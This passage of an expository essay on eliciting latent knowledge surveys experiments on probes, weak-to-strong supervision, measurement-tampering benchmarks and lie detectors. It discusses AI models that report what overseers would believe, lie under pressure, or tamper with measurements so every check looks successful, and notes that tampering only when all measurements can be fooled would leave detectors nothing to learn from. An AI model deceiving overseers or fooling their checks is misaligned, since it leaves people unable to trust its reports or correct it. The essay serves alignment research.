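Burns assumed that the model would not try to hide its representations, and did not aim for a worst-case solution. The proposal also works only if the model has a reason to represent truth on questions that no human can answer. Burns suggested that if a model reads a series of correct answers to such questions and knows the answer to the next one, it will predict another correct answer. Tracking whether a text is true would then help it predict what follows, as tracking the text's mood does.

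The claim that there are only a few candidates has attracted strong objections. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy the formula perfectly. For example, let h be 1 if the question contains an even number of words and 0 if it doesn't, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) = h − h = 0, and the smaller of h and 1 − h is also 0, so the loss is zero.

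This doesn't show that a probe will learn such a property, or that the network represents it in a form the probe can read. That depends on inductive bias, as Farquhar and colleagues point out. Burns's approach therefore has the same problem as training a reporter, because consistency alone isn't enough to pick out the truth. Farquhar and colleagues found that probes often picked up the stated opinion of a character in the prompt instead of the right answer. They expect future methods to also have trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of someone it is simulating.

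A commenter on Burns's proposal gave another reason to expect many candidates. If a network stored each fact separately, a probe could count either the fact or its negation as "true" in each case and still be perfectly consistent. Twenty facts would allow 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million. The commenter thought real networks were unlikely to store facts this way, but might well store them in groups, such as claims that one political party accepts and another rejects. Those groups could also combine in a huge number of ways.

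### The "don't know" test

If the search narrows the candidates to the model's beliefs and human beliefs, Burns's proposal is to tell them apart with questions that the model can answer but people can't. The feature for human beliefs should give a probability near 50% on these questions, because people don't know the answers, while the feature for the model's beliefs should give a probability near 0% or 100%.

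The test fails on the robber's screen because the overseer and the model are both confident there. Neither feature indicates "don't know", so researchers can't tell the two apart by confidence. When a commenter raised cases where people are confidently wrong, Burns replied that researchers can choose test questions on which people clearly have no opinion. The commenter agreed that this might work. Researchers would use those questions to identify the model's feature, then read that feature to find out about the diamond.

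That is a good answer if the same feature represents the model's beliefs in both settings. But a feature that gives confident answers about obscure facts might not track the truth about faked footage, and testing it on obscure facts wouldn't reveal that.

The test also needs a knowledge gap. If the gap is 0.1%, a set of 10,000 questions contains only about ten that the model gets right and its overseers don't, and the overseers will be confidently wrong about some of those. Researchers could look for more such questions in fields where the model knows more than its overseers.

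A feature's confidence is also hard to interpret. In contrast-consistent search, a probe that answers 50% to both versions of a question has a loss of 0.25, while a confident and consistent probe has none. Training on questions that people can't answer would therefore penalise a probe for accurately reporting that people don't know. Researchers could avoid this by training on easier questions, but the probe might still be overconfident on hard ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, mixed maths problems with political value judgments to test whether such methods would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics. None of the methods did this reliably.

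Another commenter suggested comparing how logically consistent the candidates are. If a feature marks both "P" and "P implies Q" as true, it should also mark "Q" as true. A system that knows more than people may have more coherent beliefs than the people it simulates. This test doesn't require anyone to be uncertain, so it could still work where people are confidently wrong. Near human level, though, the difference in coherence might be too small to measure.

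### What success at human level can show

Burns saw an important advantage in methods that use no human labels. Since they don't depend on what people know, success on questions that people can answer might be evidence that they will work on harder ones. But Burns also warned that current language models may have features that correspond roughly to what a human would say is true, and no separate feature for the model's own beliefs. That feature might appear only in systems that know more than people. A method that works well today could therefore be finding human beliefs, which researchers want to avoid in later systems.

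Even if both features already exist, ordinary accuracy tests can hardly distinguish them near human level. If they differ on 0.5% of questions, a test of 1,000 questions will contain about five that separate them, and a probe that makes dozens of unrelated mistakes could have found either feature. The probe would be useful in both cases while the gap stayed small, but the developers would have little evidence about how it would behave in a more knowledgeable system.

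Christiano agreed with much of Burns's proposal but thought the central issue was whether reporting the truth is simpler than using everything the model knows to produce whatever answer earns the lowest loss. Whether to use labels mattered less, because if a network represents truth simply enough, a reporter trained on labels should also learn to read that representation. Christiano thought truthful reporting was more likely than not to be simpler, "at least for some time past human level", and considered testing this a priority for alignment research. If the representation was very simple, Christiano expected that researchers could rule out most of the alternatives with stricter consistency checks.

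That is probably the most direct support for the small-gap argument from someone who also helped describe how it might fail. But it is a judgment about likelihood, and Christiano had doubts about the reasons Burns gave. A model that understands things people don't might represent whether a sentence is true, but in a form that is hard to decode. Burns thought models would represent truth much as current models represent sentiment. Burns put the chance that the hypothesis was true at about 75% to 80%, but most of that depended on researchers being able to easily modify a model to make it true.

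Christiano was most concerned about systems that do not learn from human writing. A language model learns to predict sentences written by people, many of them true, which may keep its representation of truth close to human language. A network that learns to play Go may represent a lot of information about a position without linking that information to sentences. Christiano particularly wanted to know whether methods like Burns's would work on such networks.

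## Experiments with a built-in gap between overseer and model

Researchers can't grade a reporter's answers to questions that no person can answer. They can instead choose questions with known answers and hide those answers from a simulated overseer. If the model repeats the overseer's mistakes, it may have learned to imitate the overseer. If it answers correctly where the overseer is wrong, it must be drawing on something the overseer didn't supply.

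### Christiano's translation experiment

Christiano proposed such a test in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. It uses a language model that has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations. Its overseers want it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They train it to answer well on grammar and word meanings, which they can check with a textbook and a dictionary, but they can't judge a speaker's tone. Bilingual speakers then grade the model's answers about tone.

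The model already has some information about tone, because it uses tone to predict the next word. If it still answers badly, it probably hasn't learned to report that information. The design also makes imitation recognisable, because an overseer with only a dictionary would take a sarcastic "what a brilliant idea" as praise, and a reporter that predicted the overseer's answer would label it as praise too.

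Christiano guessed that training on grammar and definitions alone would not be enough. He thought the training was more likely to work if the overseers also penalised implausible answers about tone. Even someone who knows no French can see that a definition of *en colère* doesn't answer whether the author is angry or sad. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

Although models usually generalize better from a thousand varied categories, the proposal deliberately uses only three to five kinds of question, because developers will face only a few big jumps from questions people can check to questions they can't. Christiano also recommended comparing the model with a second one whose overseers could judge tone, since tone might simply be harder than grammar.

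The later experiments keep the hidden answers but replace the overseer with something easier to control, such as a misleading prompt, a fixed rule for making mistakes or a weaker model.

### Probes and the opinions of Alice

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* tested contrast-consistent search on six language models and ten question datasets. This method trains a probe to find a consistent true-or-false signal inside a network. The probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that they chose each option equally often. Probes trained on correct labels were right 83.7% of the time. These averages leave out one model that had already trained on most of the datasets.

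One part of the experiment made a model's answers less accurate without changing its knowledge. The prompt began with several questions and wrong answers, in the hope that the model would continue the pattern. Most of the models did not, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe was reading something other than the model's output.

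It could still have been reading human beliefs instead of the model's own, and Burns acknowledged that the experiment wasn't designed to tell the two apart.

In one test, Farquhar and colleagues used prompts that contained a film review and a statement of whether a character called Alice thought it was positive or negative. Alice's opinion was chosen at random, so it could differ from the review's actual sentiment. The probes predicted her opinion accurately but not the sentiment. In another test, the researchers added an irrelevant word, either "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each prompt. Many probes learned to detect which word was there, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance.

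In a third test, Alice is closer to an overseer with a blind spot. The task was to identify the topic of a text. In the worked examples, Alice answered correctly on every topic except companies, which she always got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt did not give Alice's answer to the final text. Half of the test texts were about companies, so Alice's answer was wrong on about half the questions.

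Almost half of the probes trained by contrast-consistent search gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. All the probes had the same training data and differed only in their random starting values. In this experiment, training did not favor a truthful reporter over one that simulates a human, and chance determined which it produced. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly got the company texts right.

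Farquhar and colleagues note that their probes might not track Alice's beliefs. In the film-review test, a probe could succeed by detecting whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the proposed answer. So the experiments show that a probe can miss the truth, but they don't show that the network represents Alice's view of the world.

They also found that harmless changes to the prompt could affect how well probes worked. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, one model's probes did better when the prompt asked for literal answers. The researchers could see which wording worked best because they had the correct answers, but a developer with a real knowledge gap wouldn't have them.

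### Models that make mistakes for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. On addition problems, for instance, Bob accepted a result only if its first digit was one too high. When asked whether a city was in the northern hemisphere, Bob said yes if the city was east of Greenwich.

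The researchers trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions, then tested them on Bob's hardest. When Alice answers, the model's output is the same as the right answer, so a probe could learn to predict either. A probe that has learned to predict the model's output will repeat Bob's mistakes when he answers.

Each probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On Bob's hard questions, a probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average. On Alice's hard questions, a probe trained on correct answers scored 0.87. The best method trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, closing 75% of the gap between 0.53 and 0.87. Without the jump in difficulty, the best method closed 89%.

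The probes worked best in the middle layers of the network. Those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as the best one on the training questions. This rule doesn't require knowing anything about Bob.

Contrast-consistent search closed 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on everything, including Bob's hard questions. This is disappointing because the method's main attraction is that it can learn from unlabelled questions. Another approach flagged cases in which the network's internal activity looked unusual compared with Alice's easy questions. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, without seeing any examples of Bob's behaviour.

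These results show that probes can separate the truth from a trained habit of giving wrong answers. The probes also closed a larger share of the gap when the original model was more capable, which is encouraging for future models. But the researchers had trained the models on Alice's correct answers to hard questions as well as easy ones, and real overseers couldn't do that for questions beyond their knowledge. The models could also tell from the name "Bob" when to make mistakes, and the mistakes all followed one simple rule. A human overseer's mistakes aren't labeled, and a reporter that has learned to predict them may never have been trained to give the better answer.

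### Fake diamonds and faked audits

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built a version of the SmartVault in Python. The vault is a list containing a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run several lines of code, and then three measurements check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether printing them produces the word "Diamond". In one faked success, the robber removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, while other code makes the vault report the right shine and print the right word.

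The overseers have two sets of examples. In the trusted set, the actions are simple enough for them to rule out tampering, so the measurements are always right. In the untrusted set, some measurements are fake, and the overseers don't know which. The task is to train a model on both sets to score real successes higher than fake ones. Every case in this comparison looks perfect to the overseers, so a model that has learned only to predict the measurements can't tell the real successes from the fake ones.

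Roger and colleagues made three other datasets with the same structure:

| Dataset | What the overseers measure | Fake successes in training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed contents | 10% of untrusted examples | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would find in three checks | 13% of all examples | The best technique beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
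| Properties of edited text | Signs of three edits | 2% of all examples | The best technique beat the baselines but fell short of training on true labels |
| Correctness of programs | Whether the program passes its tests | 5% of untrusted examples | No technique closed much of the gap between the baselines and training on true labels |

In the vault data, real successes made up 40% of the untrusted examples, so one in five apparent successes was fake. This gap is small compared with those in the other experiments, but far too large for protecting a diamond. The paper is inconsistent about how well the techniques worked on this dataset. According to its discussion, none came close to a probe trained on the true labels, but according to its summary, four did.

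Training on trusted examples is the baseline strategy from the 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues, and these datasets show how it can fail. On the stories, probes trained this way did worse than chance. They had learned something that distinguished real successes from fake ones, but they gave the fakes higher scores.

The best technique on the stories and edited texts looked for traces of tampering by training a probe to recognise untrusted cases in which the measurements disagreed, such as a vault with the right hardness but no "Diamond" in the printout. It assumes that the same internal signs of interference also appear when tampering fools every measurement. It also requires some tampering attempts to fail visibly, because an AI that tampered only when it could fool every measurement would leave no such examples to learn from.

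Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering themselves instead of letting an AI discover it through training. They considered the vault their least realistic dataset. The programming data was closest to a problem that developers would soon face, and there the new techniques did worse than the simple baselines. One reason may be that the models could barely predict which tests a program would pass, whereas ELK assumes a predictor that understands what is going on.

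### Strong models with weak supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model as the overseer. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. A second copy of the large model trained on correct labels, to show what it could do with perfect supervision. They measured success by the share of the gap that the student closed:

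share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student that is right 70% of the time has recovered half the gap between a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 80%. A student that perfectly imitated its supervisor would also be right 60% of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered over 40% when the gap was small but almost nothing with the weakest supervisors. Students did worst at predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, usually recovering about 10% and almost never more than 20%, even when they were only a little larger than their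 supervisors.

On preference prediction, the task closest to how developers train chatbots, a small difference in model size did not by itself lead students to outperform their supervisors. This result counts against the small-gap argument.

#### How often students copied mistakes

Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which shows that the students copied some mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and a student agrees with it on 80%, the two must share wrong answers on at least 10%.

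Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues had expected the opposite, since larger students had more capacity to learn their supervisors' habits. The pattern held on all three kinds of task and was especially strong on the questions the supervisor had got wrong.

So copying was most common when the gap was smallest. This is weak evidence against the idea that training near the overseer's level favours truthful reporting, because a student only slightly better than its supervisor would have got many of the same questions wrong anyway. Agreement on mistakes can't show whether the student learned to imitate its supervisor or was unable to answer correctly.

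Imitation seems to have been a bigger problem at large gaps. Students usually kept improving during training when the gap was small, but when it was large, they often improved at first and then got worse before they had seen all the training data once, as they began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on chatbot preferences and 15 more on language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from a mathematical analysis that a weak supervisor limits the student and that too much training makes the student overfit to the supervisor.

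Burns and colleagues could reduce the copying by rewarding students for trusting themselves. They changed the training loss to

loss = (1 − α) × mismatch with the supervisor's label + α × mismatch with the student's own confident answer

and gradually raised α to 0.5, or 0.75 for the largest students. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the student was only slightly stronger than its supervisor, the change tended to make results slightly worse. A developer who tested it only on small gaps might therefore abandon a method that would later be useful.

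#### Small steps and easy questions

The bootstrapping plan assumes that people can cross a large gap in small steps. Burns and colleagues tried this by having the weakest model supervise a slightly stronger one, which then supervised the next, with two intermediate models before the largest. On chess puzzles, this recovered more of the gap than having the weakest model supervise the student directly, especially for the largest students. It helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on chatbot preferences. Small steps help most where a small gap is much easier to cross than a large one, which was clearly true only of chess.

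They also tested training on easy questions with perfect labels. Lichess, a chess website, rates each puzzle's difficulty based on how people do on it. Models trained only on easy puzzles improved on average, but on puzzles rated 2,000 or above they did about as well as the same models without this training, or slightly worse. This suggests that training on correct answers to easy questions may not bring out everything a model knows. On language tasks, however, large models trained on easy examples often did well.

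### When the overseer is easy to imitate

A small language model may be an unusually hard overseer to imitate, because its mistakes are rather arbitrary and the large model had no earlier training in predicting them. But a model trained on human writing has had a lot of training in predicting people. Burns and colleagues therefore tested what happens when the overseer is easy to imitate.

The researchers first built supervisors from part of the student's own internal activity, which guaranteed that the student could reproduce every mistake. The students did little better than these supervisors. The researchers then trained students on labels with the same number of mistakes placed at random, so there was no pattern in the mistakes to learn. These students did far better than their labels. The supervisors were equally accurate in both cases, so the difference came from how predictable their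 mistakes were.

They then wrote the supervisor's answer into every prompt, so the students only had to copy it. Average recovery fell from about 20% of the gap to 0.2%, as the students imitated the supervisor almost perfectly. Rewarding the students for confidence in their own answers helped in a few tasks, but average recovery was still only 4.6%, compared with about 80% on the original tasks.

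This is the strongest experimental support here for the worry that training produces a human-simulating reporter. Copying a word from the prompt is an extreme case, and predicting a person's mistakes takes more work. But that prediction might be nearly as easy if the reporter can draw on a capable predictor that already contains a model of people, as the last section described. Nobody knows how easy it would be for a real reporter.

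### Finding answers without an overseer

If training on an overseer's labels teaches a model to copy the overseer, developers could do without the labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model invent its own. (Wen had also led the separate 2024 experiment on training that misleads evaluators.) Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for a set of labels that make sense together. It scores a set of labelled examples D by

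U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D)

The first part is high if the model can predict the label yᵢ of each example xᵢ from all the other labeled examples. The second, I(D), counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to a sum as correct. Without this penalty, the method could score well by giving every example the same label. There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the method starts with a few random labels, adds or changes one at a time, and usually keeps changes that raise the score.

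Training on the invented labels worked as well as training on correct ones for judging maths solutions and for TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA result is more interesting here because its questions cover things many people get wrong, so a method that reproduced popular beliefs should have done badly.

To test a case where the model knows more than people, Wen and colleagues showed it pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man had written. People were right about 60% of the time on 100 test examples. The model reached 80% with labels it had invented, the same as with correct labels. Human training labels were right only 53.8% of the time, and a model given them as examples did not reach its full ability. They are a weak comparison, though, because labels barely better than chance contain little to learn from or imitate.

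People were wrong on 40% of the pairs and the model on 20%, so the knowledge gap was between 20%, if people also made all of the model's mistakes, and 40%, if they made none of them. Predictions of the model's answers and of people's answers would have differed on between 20% and 60% of the pairs. Even the low end of these ranges is far larger than the small gap that the argument assumes.

The method failed when Wen and colleagues chose a preference that the model had no reason to guess. They generated pairs of poems and treated the one that mentioned the sun as better, but told the model only to choose the better poem, and it did no better than chance. Coherence leads the model to a concept that is already salient to it, which may not be the one the developer wants. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this condition, proving that such self-improvement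 works when the pretrained model approximates the process that generates the real data well.

As with contrast-consistent search, coherence alone can't distinguish the truth about a faked camera picture from what people would say about it. The blog experiment shows that the method can beat people when they are guessing, but it doesn't show what happens when they are confidently wrong.

### Describing the overseer's faults

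*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* keeps the overseer but tells the model how the overseer is biased. In the one-digit addition test described earlier, models trained with accurate descriptions of the bias judged 73.8% of the answers correctly on average, against 51.5% for models trained without descriptions. The original model had already agreed with wrong answers 47.4% of the time, so training without descriptions had left an existing tendency in place.

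A second experiment used political writing. The researchers trained a model on responses written from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and each prompt named the viewpoint. At test time, the prompt asked for an unbiased response, a description that had never appeared in training. An AI grader judged the model even-handed on 64.8% of 1,350 pairs of opposing prompts. Models trained without viewpoint labels scored 49.8%, and models trained with randomly shuffled labels scored 49.4%.

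But the original model, with no training on biased responses, scored 82.0%. The biased training had lowered the score by about 32 percentage points, and the labels recovered 15 of them. The method may help developers who have to train on flawed feedback, but good behaviour the model had before the biased training is easier to recover than knowledge that no overseer has ever rewarded.

Neither experiment contains a knowledge gap. The addition overseer knows the right answer and rewards agreement anyway, and the political test has no hidden fact to report. The paper uses the ELK problem only as motivation, so its results don't directly show whether a model would report something its overseer couldn't see. The researchers are also unsure whether a model would take the description of an ideal overseer literally or picture a real, fallible one.

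### Catching lies is a different problem

Some recent research on honesty tests whether a model contradicts itself. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Anthropic, 2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues asked models a question neutrally to find out what they believed. They then asked again under pressure, for example by having the model play a company spokesperson. They treated a second answer that contradicted the first as a possible lie, and used another AI system to remove doubtful cases.

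This tests whether a model contradicts its own stated belief, which is a different failure from human simulation. A human-simulating reporter would say the diamond was safe both when asked neutrally and under pressure. Its answers would match, so even a perfect detector of such contradictions would miss it.

The experiment's findings on generalization are still useful. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings and trained models from Google's Gemma 3 family to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking an untrained model. Adding more varied lies to the training data didn't help.

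The detectors seemed to learn what particular lies looked like. A detector trained on models that falsely denied being able to produce ASCII pictures also worked on models that deliberately played bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. A reporter could generalize just as narrowly, answering truthfully on every kind of question its overseers had checked but failing on a new kind. The labels were also uncertain, as about a quarter changed when the second AI system reviewed them. This shows how hard it is to establish what a model believes, even when people know the facts.

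Another possible explanation is that a model can't always identify why it gave an answer. In one setting, a star marked the answer the model should choose, and the model justified its choice without mentioning the star. If the part of the network that writes explanations has no access to the part that detected the star, training the model to confess can't make its explanations accurate. ELK has a similar limit, since a reporter can only report knowledge it can access.

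Qwen3-235B, a large untrained model, did much better at spotting lies, scoring 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt. Models were also better at judging a transcript as an outside observer than at answering "Did you lie?" about themselves. Judging transcripts helps with lies that are visible in the text, but the wording of a false report about the diamond may give no sign that it is false.

### Answers that people already knew

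All of these experiments needed an answer key, so somebody already knew the hidden truth, and the models may have learned it from people. Christiano saw this problem in the translation experiment. Honest explanations of French sentences are far more common than convincing nonsense about them in the text that language models train on. A model might generalize honestly about French for that reason alone, and the reason wouldn't apply to facts that no person had ever written down.

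Burns and colleagues call this "pretraining leakage" and think it may have made their results too optimistic. The same concern applies to the blog posts, since much human writing reveals the sex of its author, and to the Python vault, since programmers understand every trick in it. A student that outperforms its weak supervisor might be reporting what it knows or predicting what a better-informed person would write. The experiments can rule out imitation of the overseer who supplied the labels, but not imitation of human experts. A student that imitated experts would be the upgraded simulator again, and it would fail where the experts' knowledge ran out.

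Burns and colleagues ran one experiment that mostly avoided this. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to label pictures for two newer vision systems that had learned from images alone, with no names or descriptions. The probes trained on those labels were more accurate than AlexNet:

| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Accuracy with correct labels | Share of gap recovered |
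|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller vision system | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| Larger vision system | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

So a student can outperform its supervisor without having read the answers. The student with the larger gap recovered a smaller share of it, though two students are too few to establish a trend. The categories were still ordinary human ones, and a person could check every picture.

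The mistakes in these experiments also differ from those of human overseers. Bob's mistakes follow a rule, and a small language model's mistakes have different causes from a person's. Burns and colleagues suggested having third graders supervise a strong model, so that the mistakes would at least be human. Most of the gaps are also large, because researchers need many disagreements to measure anything. The evidence about small gaps therefore comes mainly from trends across larger ones, and those trends differed between chess, language tasks and chatbot preferences.

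Christiano suggested moving to a game such as StarCraft or Go, with an AI player that had never read anything about the game and so could not copy its answers from human text. Overseers could train the player to answer some questions about its games, such as which stones are safe in Go, then test it on others, such as what it expects its opponent to do. The researchers would still have to choose questions whose answers a good human player could grade.

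## Where the argument stops holding as models learn more than their overseers

Each main part of the small-gap argument depends on what the model knows, and each can fail separately. Truthful and human-simulating answers may differ so often that the simulator's errors do serious harm. Careful checks may stop revealing which answer is right. Simulating a person may also become simpler than translating the predictor's concepts, and training could then favour the simulator even if every label is correct.

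### More disagreements and weaker checks

A human-simulating reporter does more harm when its answers often differ from the truthful ones, but it is also easier to catch. Suppose the answers differ on 40% of questions, and a careful check identifies the truthful one 95% of the time. Checking seven random questions then gives overseers a better than 95% chance of catching a reporter that predicts their first impressions.

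Weak checks are a bigger problem for the argument. The check success rate, c, can fall below the 0.5 that people would get by guessing, because when a check finds nothing wrong, people normally keep their first answer, which in a disagreement is the human-simulating reporter's answer. If checks never found anything, c would be 0.

In this example, a model keeps learning while its overseers stay the same. Careful checks can correct the overseers' first answers on only 12% of questions. The model learns the correct answers to those questions before it learns any facts the checks can't establish, and it is right whenever the two reporters disagree. The numbers here and in the table below are invented. The truthful reporter's lead in matching the labels is d(2c − 1), as before, and the last column shows how often an upgraded simulator, which predicts the result of the check, gives a wrong answer.

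| Situation | d | c | Truthful reporter's lead (percentage points) | First answers that checks overturn | Upgraded simulator's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 1% | 1 | +1 | 1% | 0% |
| Model knows all that checks can establish | 12% | 1 | +12 | 12% | 0% |
| Model knows twice as much | 24% | 0.5 | 0 | 12% | 12% |
| Model knows much more | 40% | 0.3 | −16 | 12% | 28% |
| Same gap, much better checks | 40% | 0.95 | +36 | 38% | 2% |

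At first, the model's growing knowledge helps, because it produces more disagreements that the checks settle correctly. Once d passes 12%, each further percentage point of disagreement reduces the truthful reporter's lead by one point. When d is 40% and c is 0.3, the reporters disagree on 4,000 of 10,000 questions. The labels match the truthful reporter on 1,200 of these and the simulator on 2,800, so even a simulator that predicts first impressions leads by 16 percentage points. An upgraded simulator would have overtaken the truthful reporter much earlier, as soon as the checks began to produce errors.

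The bottom row has just as many disagreements, but the labels strongly favour the truthful reporter. So a large knowledge gap does not by itself ruin training.

The table doesn't show which reporter is simpler because that depends on how the predictor represents the world. If the predictor uses unfamiliar concepts, or already contains a model of people that the reporter can reuse, training could favour a simulator even in the top row.

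### Why AI assistance may fall behind

Overseers can also learn more. Christiano and colleagues consider giving them AI assistants that automate "doing science", by which they mean everything people do to improve their picture of the world, from reading books to running experiments. They assume the assistants are capable and honest. A person with this help could operate the vault using newly discovered physics, invent tricks that depend on it, and label the results. A reporter that reasons only with people's original concepts would get those cases wrong.

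The objection is that people may need much more effort than the predictor to acquire some kinds of knowledge. The predictor learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error, and nobody has to understand the adjustments. The assistants, however, must improve people's understanding through steps that people can follow. There is no obvious reason why the two processes should take the same effort to acquire the same knowledge.

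Their example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful version might cost far less than training a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Biologists could end up understanding little about these networks except that their predictions are excellent.

The amount of computation matters because Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more than training the same system without it. Otherwise developers would have an economic reason to skip it. With so little extra computation, the assistants might teach people only part of what the predictor knows. A reporter could then reason using only what people had been taught and, as far as anyone could tell, answer every training question correctly. It would fail when the vault used something people hadn't been taught.

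This is an argument that assistance could fall behind, and Christiano and colleagues accept that someone might refute it by showing that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can. For example, they suggest that if an AI found a deeper theory of physics, people might learn it efficiently by working out how the new structures give rise to the familiar ones.

### When the best model drops the concepts people use

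Another proposal, imitative generalization, uses gradient descent to improve people's understanding directly. It searches through changes to a person's picture of the world, estimates how well the person would predict after adopting each one, and picks the best, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. If it works, people would no longer have to discover everything through science, which is slower.

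The search selects for good predictions, and the picture of the world that predicts best may not include diamonds or robbers. The hope is that the search will add facts, about transistors for example, and leave "diamond" and "robber" with their usual meanings. But it might also keep the words and change what they refer to, which would be worse if nobody noticed. People who adopted such a picture could predict the camera footage very well and not know whether the diamond was still in the room. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, an ontology being the set of things and categories someone uses to describe the world.

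A question can have a clear answer even when the AI's ontology has no matching concept. Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, so nothing in its description stays the same from one minute to the next. Someone asks it whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. The AI should still answer yes if the chair has just been standing there, and the answer is clearly no if somebody has swapped it for a replica.

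Other concepts are too imprecise to test a training method. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who blame flu on "miasma", or bad air, questioning an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI could reasonably say that miasma was present, since the word stands for whatever causes such outbreaks. That answer would be misleading if someone had poisoned the guests. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't reject a training method over a question like this, because the people asking it have no precise idea of what miasma is.

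The diamond is more like the chair, so the difficulty is finding the right translation. Christiano and colleagues compare this task to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our universe, with a program that turns the code into video. Discovering the code by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching its parts to everyday objects might take only a few, because the right match could be obvious once found. Developers can't spend years on every new predictor, so they would need to describe how people recognise a correct match and build that into training. Christiano and colleagues do not know how to do this for every possible predictor.

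### How far assistance could move the limit

These objections target a method that must work however much the predictor knows. The small-gap argument requires only that assistance keep up with the predictor until a better method is ready.

In the illustration, suppose assistants help overseers correct their first answers on 30% of questions instead of 12%. With d still at 40%, c rises from 0.3 to 0.75. The labels now favour the truthful reporter by 20 points instead of favouring the simulator by 16, and the upgraded simulator's error rate falls from 28% to 10%. That is a large improvement from one change, though 10% is still far too high for guarding a diamond.

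Overseers also need to learn only enough to recognise a bad plan, not everything the predictor knows. Progress in AI that makes the predictor more knowledgeable can make the assistants better too.

If they were handed a powerful AI with little time to prepare, Christiano and colleagues would themselves use assistance, pushing debate and similar techniques as far as possible. They expect this to have a good chance of catching many bad reporters, especially with deliberately tricky test cases. They would also train some reporters on data the predictor had never seen, so that the predictor would be uncertain about what the human evaluators could detect.

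None of this removes the limit. If the model went on learning until d reached 60%, while assisted checks could still correct only 30% of first answers, c would be back at 0.5. The checks have to improve as fast as the model does, and the assistants have to be trustworthy throughout.

### Whether the failure would be gradual or sudden

A gradual change in what the model knows can abruptly change which reporter training produces. In the illustration, the truthful reporter fits the labels better by one point when d is 23%, and the simulator fits them better by one point when d is 25%. A developer who retrained the reporter for a slightly better model might therefore get a simulator instead of a truthful reporter. The same could happen when translation becomes slightly more complex than simulation.

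This boundary may be less sharp in real networks. A reporter could translate some concepts but simulate people's beliefs about other concepts, so it could remain truthful about the diamond's location for some time after it stopped being truthful about the camera. The overseers would then have to test each subject separately.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that the messiness of real networks might also delay the failure. In their caricature, which uses purely illustrative numbers, a method works in theory as long as the predictor's Bayes net has fewer than 10^9 parameters. In a real network, the same method might work up to 10^12, because most of the parameters don't belong to one unified model of the world. If networks grew tenfold every year, that thousandfold margin would last only three years. Christiano and colleagues don't expect messiness to make a truthful reporter easier to train,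 and suspect that it makes the job harder.

When a search picks the plans, the failure could be much more sudden. The share of attempted thefts that go undetected could jump from zero to nearly all after the predictor learns a single new trick that the checks miss.

### The dispute over a slightly larger model

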